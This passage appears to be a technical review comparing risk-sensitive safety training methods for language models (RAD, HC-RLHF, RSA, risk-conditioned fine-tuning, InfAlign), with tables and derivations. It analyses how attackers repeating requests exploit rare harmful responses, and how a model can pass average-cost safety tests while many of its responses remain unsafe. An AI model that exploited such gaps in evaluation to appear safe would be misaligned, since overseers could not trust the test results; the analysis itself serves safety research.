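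A direct limit on CVaR would allow far fewer unsafe responses than a limit on the average. If unsafe responses score 5, safe ones score $-10$ and the limit is 0, a limit on the average allows two thirds of all responses to be unsafe. A limit on the average of the worst tenth allows two thirds of that tenth to be unsafe, or 6.7% of all responses. This is ten times stricter, but an attacker would still have a 99.9% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts against a model that answered every request harmfully 6.7% of the time.

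RAD doesn't set such a limit directly. It requires the weighted $G$ to reach $\kappa$, which guarantees only

$$\rho_w(\text{trained}) \le \rho_w(\text{reference}) - \kappa + V_w,$$

where $V_w$ is the weighted reverse violation. The tail risk therefore falls by the full $\kappa$ only if $V_w$ is zero. Chittepu and colleagues expect it to approach zero near the end of training, but the constraint doesn't require this. A quantile that has become worse than the reference adds nothing to $G$, however much worse it gets.

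Lower costs for some responses in the tail can compensate for higher costs for others. Suppose the reference model's worst tenth of responses all cost 5. After training, nine tenths of that group cost $-10$ and the rest, 1% of all responses, cost 50. The weighted $G$ is $0.9 \times 15 = 13.5$, which meets the target. The CVaR falls from 5 to $-4$, but the cost of the worst 1% of responses is now ten times as high.

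### What RAD's experiments measured

The team trained Qwen2.5-3B with Safe RLHF and with seven versions of RAD, all with the same reward model, cost model and penalty for departing from the reference model. Because the reference model's average cost was close to 0, a Safe RLHF limit of $-10$ roughly matched RAD's $\kappa=10$.

The next table shows the share of responses to BeaverTails test prompts that the cost model judged safe. The last three columns show how often GPT-4o-mini judged the RAD model's response to a HarmBench prompt less harmful than Safe RLHF's, equally harmful or more harmful. The figures after ± are standard deviations over three seeds.

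| RAD weighting | Safe responses | Win | Tie | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.92 ± 0.05 | 38.0% ± 6.9 | 22.2% ± 15.0 | 39.8% ± 8.4 |
| Linear | 0.94 ± 0.03 | 34.2% ± 2.8 | 37.0% ± 12.8 | 28.9% ± 13.4 |
| Power | 0.96 ± 0.01 | 30.4% ± 2.0 | 48.9% ± 1.1 | 20.7% ± 2.7 |
| Exponential | 0.96 ± 0.01 | 28.0% ± 6.1 | 52.2% ± 7.0 | 19.9% ± 2.2 |
| Wang | 0.96 ± 0.00 | 24.7% ± 1.7 | 49.7% ± 7.4 | 25.5% ± 8.1 |
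| Single quantile (90%) | 0.88 ± 0.10 | 39.6% ± 10.6 | 28.6% ± 16.8 | 31.8% ± 9.7 |
| CVaR (worst tenth) | 0.97 ± 0.00 | 28.6% ± 7.8 | 46.5% ± 2.1 | 24.9% ± 6.6 |

Safe RLHF's safe share was 0.93, so the CVaR version cut the unsafe share from about 7% to 3%. The CVaR model's average cost was worse, with about 92% of Safe RLHF's reduction from the starting model, but its worst tenth of responses was clearly better. This pattern is expected if constraining the average is part of the problem. RePO's results don't show it, because its average cost improved too.

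Safe RLHF and RAD use different optimisers, which could explain some of the difference. The equal-weight version helps to check this because it uses RAD's optimiser but targets the average. It did no better than Safe RLHF, and its safe share was 0.92, compared with 0.97 for the CVaR version. The size of that gap is uncertain, given a spread of 0.05 over only three seeds, but the results suggest that emphasising the tail helped and that changing the optimiser alone did not.

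The improvement carried over only weakly to HarmBench, whose prompts were not used in training. The CVaR version won 28.6% of comparisons and lost 24.9%, a difference smaller than the spread across seeds in either figure. The power and exponential weightings had clearer leads. Since these figures compare pairs of responses, they don't show how many of either model's responses were harmful.

"Safe" in the table means a cost below zero, which may not match the boundary between safe and unsafe in human labels. Chittepu and colleagues give only a ranking loss for their cost model, and that loss doesn't set a zero point. If they trained on that loss alone, the safe shares depend on an arbitrary cut-off. The comparisons of averages and tails would still hold because they depend only on differences in cost.

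### How far into the tail the samples reach

RAD draws two responses per prompt during training. Both are harmless 98% of the time if a request has a 1% chance of a harmful response, and 99.98% of the time if the chance is one in 10,000. To estimate quantiles, RAD pools the costs from all prompts and processors. This makes the worst tenth measurable, but a batch of a few hundred responses is too small to measure the worst ten-thousandth.

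RAD's update also doesn't account for how extreme the worst responses are. A response gets credit for each tracked quantile that its cost doesn't exceed. A response with a cost of 1,000 exceeds them all and gets no credit, the same as a response just above the highest quantile.

Pooling also matters for repeated attempts, because the even, concentrated and Beta models from earlier share one pooled cost distribution. Any weighting of its quantiles therefore gives all three the same score. With a cost of 3 for harmful responses, $-3$ for harmless ones and a harm rate of 1%, all three have a CVaR of $-2.4$ over the worst tenth.

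Two of RAD's weightings happen to have a simple interpretation in terms of attempts. The expected cost of the worst of $N$ independent draws is

$$\int_0^1 N q^{N-1}\, Q(q)\, dq,$$

because the worst draw is below the quantile at $q$ with probability $q^N$. RAD's linear weighting, $2q$, is this formula with $N=2$, and its power weighting, which the team set to $3q^2$, is the formula with $N=3$. These are draws from the pooled distribution, so they describe someone who tries two or three random requests. An objective for 1,000 attempts would put 63% of its weight on the top 0.1% of responses, which few batches would sample well.

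### Statistical confidence about the average

A developer may want to know that a finished model meets its limit, whether that limit is on average cost or another quantity. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* offers a method called HC-RLHF for this purpose. It requires that the probability of returning a model whose true average cost exceeds the limit be at most $\delta$, for example 10%.

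HC-RLHF first divides the prompts into a training set and a test set. During training, it applies a deliberately pessimistic constraint,

$$\text{mean cost} + K \times \text{standard deviation} \le \tau,$$

where $\tau$ is the limit and $K$ depends on $\delta$ and the sample sizes. The extra term makes the model more likely to pass the test that follows. On the held-out prompts, the procedure computes an upper confidence bound on the average cost,

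$$U = \bar{C} + t\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{m}},$$

where $\bar{C}$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of $m$ costs, and $t$ comes from Student's $t$-distribution. If $U$ is at or below the limit, the procedure returns the model. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found", and the developer can fall back on an earlier model.

The procedure can return a bad model only if the true average exceeds the limit while $U$ doesn't, which means the true average exceeds its upper bound $U$. This happens with probability at most $\delta$, provided the sample mean is approximately normal.

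A model can pass this test with a very unsafe distribution. Suppose the held-out average is $-1$, the standard deviation is 10, and there are 4,000 test prompts. With $\delta = 0.1$, the upper bound is

$$-1 + 1.28 \times \frac{10}{\sqrt{4{,}000}} \approx -0.80,$$

so the model passes with a limit of 0. If the costs are normally distributed, about 46% of its responses have a cost above zero. More test prompts would give a tighter bound on the average and leave the 46% unchanged.

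The pessimistic constraint discourages a wide spread of costs, which should indirectly remove some extreme responses, but it gives no useful bound on them. If the mean lies half a standard deviation below zero, Cantelli's inequality allows up to 80% of responses to be unsafe.

HC-RLHF also trains its cost model only on harmlessness rankings, so even a high-confidence estimate of the average cost is on a scale whose zero is arbitrary.

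In 30 trials with Qwen2-1.5B, the procedure never returned a model that broke the limit. This puts the 95% upper bound on the failure rate at 9.5%, just low enough to support the promised maximum of 10%. Another experiment trained one Llama 3.2 3B model with each method at each of five limits. Safe RLHF met limits of 0, $-4$ and $-7$ but missed $-9$ and $-12$, while HC-RLHF met all five. GPT-4 rated HC-RLHF's response less harmful on 46 of 100 test prompts and Safe RLHF's on 29.

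We could learn more about harm from the same kind of test if harmful responses had a cost of 1 and harmless ones a cost of 0. If 4,000 held-out responses were all harmless, the harm rate on those prompts would be at most about 0.075% with 95% confidence. At that rate, ASR@1,000 could still be as high as 53%. Applying this bound to users also assumes that their prompts resemble the test prompts. The paper makes the same assumption and warns that users may rephrase requests to avoid detection.

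### Risk for each token and each prompt

RAD's tail consists of the worst responses across all prompts. Two other methods apply risk measures at a finer level.

*Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization via Risk-aware Stepwise Alignment* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) applies a risk measure at every token. Its method, RSA, trains first for helpfulness and then for safety, using preference pairs as DPO does. In the method's theory, the value of choosing a token depends on the bad continuations that could follow, and the same calculation repeats at each later token. Such *nested* measures are more cautious than a single CVaR over finished responses because, within the bad continuations of one token, they focus again on the bad continuations of the next.

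The training loss the team derives from this theory addresses harm less directly. Its risk term measures how far the model's token probabilities have moved from those of the helpfulness-trained model, giving more weight to the largest changes. Its information about harm comes from preference pairs collected in advance, and training doesn't include a search for the model's own worst responses.

RSA achieved a better combination of helpfulness and harmlessness than SACPO or the three Beaver models on 83 red-team prompts and 129 helpfulness prompts, with DeepSeek-R1 as the judge. Its harmlessness scores also varied less, which the team takes as evidence of a smaller tail. But the 83 red-team prompts cover eight categories of harm, or about ten per category, so the smaller variation is weak evidence about responses that occur once in 1,000 attempts.

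The team also tested versions based on Llama-3-8B-Instruct on R-Judge, a benchmark with 569 multi-turn interactions. The CVaR version of RSA had an F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, of 68.8%, compared with 62.5% for SACPO. The gain came from fewer false alarms, since its recall was slightly lower (81% compared with 83%). These scores measure how well a model recognises danger, which is a different skill from avoiding dangerous output.

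Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, compute CVaR separately for each prompt and then average over prompts:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\text{CVaR}_\alpha\big(G(x,Y)\big)\Big].$$

Here $G$ is the reward minus the penalty for moving away from the reference model, and $\text{CVaR}_\alpha$ is the average of $G$ over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of responses to prompt $x$. A smaller $\alpha$ is stricter. The objective maximises a reward and has no cost limit.

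Measuring the tail separately for each prompt matters for repeated attempts. Suppose the costs are 3 for a harmful response and $-3$ for a harmless one, and the overall harm rate is 1%. For the even model, the worst 1% of responses to every prompt are all harmful, so their cost averaged over prompts is 3. For the concentrated model, they are harmful on only 1% of prompts, so the average is $-2.94$. This objective therefore penalises the even model, which is more vulnerable to repetition, whereas the average cost and the pooled CVaR cannot distinguish the two models.

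The team's main aim was a single model with an adjustable $\alpha$, so that a developer could choose the degree of caution after training. To do this, it trained one model on many values of $\alpha$, with a small additional network that adjusts some of the model's parameters to the chosen value. The method estimates the edge of the tail with a learned threshold $\eta$, using the identity

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(Z) = \max_\eta \left\{\eta - \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\left[(\eta - Z)_+\right]\right\}.$$

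The most relevant result for the causal claim comes from the baselines, which the team trained with an earlier method, risk-averse RLHF, each at one fixed $\alpha$. These models share a method and a task but differ in how much of the distribution counts. On the safety task, the score is the negative of a Beaver cost, so a higher score is safer.

| Training target | Score on worst 20% of responses | Score on worst 80% of responses |
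|---|---|---|
| Worst 10% | 8.48 | 9.14 |
| Worst 90%, close to the average | 5.57 | 8.74 |

Training on the tail greatly improved results in the tail, as the causal claim predicts, and slightly improved the broader measure. The single adjustable model did about as well as the best fixed models, with scores of 8.54 and 9.19.

This is close to a controlled test, but Pythia-70M has only 70 million parameters, about a hundredth as many as the Beaver models. Even the strictest training level targeted the worst 10% of responses, while an attacker with 1,000 attempts exploits roughly the worst 0.1%. Training directly on that 0.1% would need well over 1,000 samples per prompt.

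### Training for the worst of N responses

In *InfAlign*, Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2025) train a model for the way it will be used, for example by an attacker who samples $N$ responses and keeps the most harmful. They draw $N$ responses to a prompt from the trained model and $N$ from the reference model, then compare the lowest-reward response from each. The *worst-of-N win rate* is how often the trained model's response is better. Training maximises this rate minus the usual penalty for moving away from the reference model.

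This looks like a new kind of optimisation problem, because the value of a response depends on the others in the sample. The team proves that its solution is nevertheless the solution to ordinary RLHF with a different reward. Let $W$ be the worst-of-N win rate, and let

$$\mathcal{R}(x,y) = \frac{\partial W}{\partial \pi(y|x)}$$

be the rate at which it rises as response $y$ becomes more probable. At the best model, no small shift of probability from one response to another can improve the objective. Ordinary RLHF with reward $\mathcal{R}$ has the same condition at its optimum, so both have the familiar solution

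$$\pi^*(y|x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\, e^{\mathcal{R}(x,y)/\beta}.$$

The difficulty is that $\mathcal{R}$ depends on $\pi^*$, the model that training is supposed to find. Solving for both exactly is impractical, so the team uses three steps:

1. Calibrate the reward by replacing each response's score with its rank $u$, the share of the reference model's responses to the same prompt that it beats.
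2. Apply a fixed transformation $\Phi(u)$ chosen for the way people will sample the model.
3. Run ordinary RLHF with $\Phi(u)$ as the reward.

The theorem shows what kind of transformation suits the worst of $N$. The reference model's worst response ranks below $u$ with probability $1-(1-u)^N$. If $F(u)$ is the share of the trained model's responses that rank below $u$, its worst response ranks above $u$ with probability $(1-F(u))^N$. The win rate is therefore

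$$W = \int_0^1 N(1-u)^{N-1}\,(1-F(u))^N\,du.$$

Making a response of rank $u_0$ more probable raises $1-F(u)$ for every $u$ below $u_0$. At the start of training, when $F(u)=u$, the derivative is

$$\mathcal{R}(u_0) = N^2\int_0^{u_0}(1-u)^{2N-2}\,du = \frac{N^2}{2N-1}\left[1-(1-u_0)^{2N-1}\right].$$

For $N=1$ this is just the rank. For $N=10$ it rises steeply for the lowest-ranked responses and then flattens. Moving a response from the bottom to the tenth percentile adds 86% of the available reward, while moving it from the median to the top adds less than a thousandth of one percent. Training therefore concentrates on avoiding the worst responses and barely distinguishes among the good ones. The ideal transformation changes as the model improves, so a fixed one is an approximation.

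The team tested worst-of-N training on Anthropic's harmlessness data and best-of-N training on helpfulness and summarisation data. Across these tasks, the method improved the win rate under the intended way of sampling by 3–8% over other RLHF methods. This modest gain supports the idea that it helps to train a model for the way it will be sampled.

The objective has no cost limit and no boundary between safe and harmful, because ranks are relative to the reference model. Training fully rewards the top-ranked response even if all of the reference model's responses to a prompt are harmful, and it penalises the lowest-ranked even if all of them are harmless. Worst-of-N training could in principle add a cost limit, but Balashankar and colleagues maximise a single reward.

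Large $N$ would also make the calibration step harder. With $N=10{,}000$, a response would earn 86% of the reward by ranking above the lowest 1 in 10,000 responses. Measuring ranks that finely would take more than 10,000 reference responses for every training prompt.

### Helpfulness and tests at large N

Stricter training could make a model safer simply by making it less useful. By their own measures, most of these methods avoided that.

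RePO raised average reward by 1.01 over Alpaca-7B, while Safe RLHF lowered it by 0.71. On Llama 3.2 3B, the changes were $+0.16$ and $-1.20$, respectively. These rewards come from the reward model used in training, which may score longer answers higher. In one published example, Safe RLHF refuses in a single sentence and RePO in a long paragraph of advice, so RePO's higher reward may partly come from longer refusals.

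RAD's CVaR version had the highest safe share, but it and the linear and single-quantile versions won fewer helpfulness comparisons than Safe RLHF, according to the reward model. The power, exponential and Wang versions matched Safe RLHF on helpfulness and reached a safe share of 0.96, so they look like the better compromise. HC-RLHF did better than Safe RLHF on both helpfulness and safety. GPT-4 preferred HC-RLHF's response for helpfulness on 55 of 100 prompts and Safe RLHF's on 30.

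The safety task in the risk-conditioned experiments gave no separate credit for helpfulness, so it can't show this trade-off. The trade-off does appear in another of the team's tasks, completing film reviews in a positive tone. Training on the worst 10% instead of the worst 90% raised the score of the worst fifth of responses from 0.29 to 0.66, but lowered the average over the worst 80% from 0.89 to 0.79. The standard deviations are about 0.25, so both changes are uncertain.

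The RePO and RAD tests also lacked harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as those in XSTest, which would most clearly reveal over-cautious training. A model's average reward-model score on safety prompts can stay high even if it refuses ordinary requests more often.

The RePO and RAD experiments did not include repeated attempts at the same request, so they can't show whether the remaining harm is concentrated on a few requests or spread thinly over many. A direct test would sample models that differ only in their training objective hundreds or thousands of times per request, then compare their ASR@N using the same judge.

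InfAlign came closest, since its harmlessness experiments compared the worst of $N$ responses for several values of $N$. But they measured a win rate against the reference model, not how often $N$ attempts produce a harmful answer. A model could win every comparison and still give a harmful answer to every request, as long as the reference model's worst answers were more harmful.
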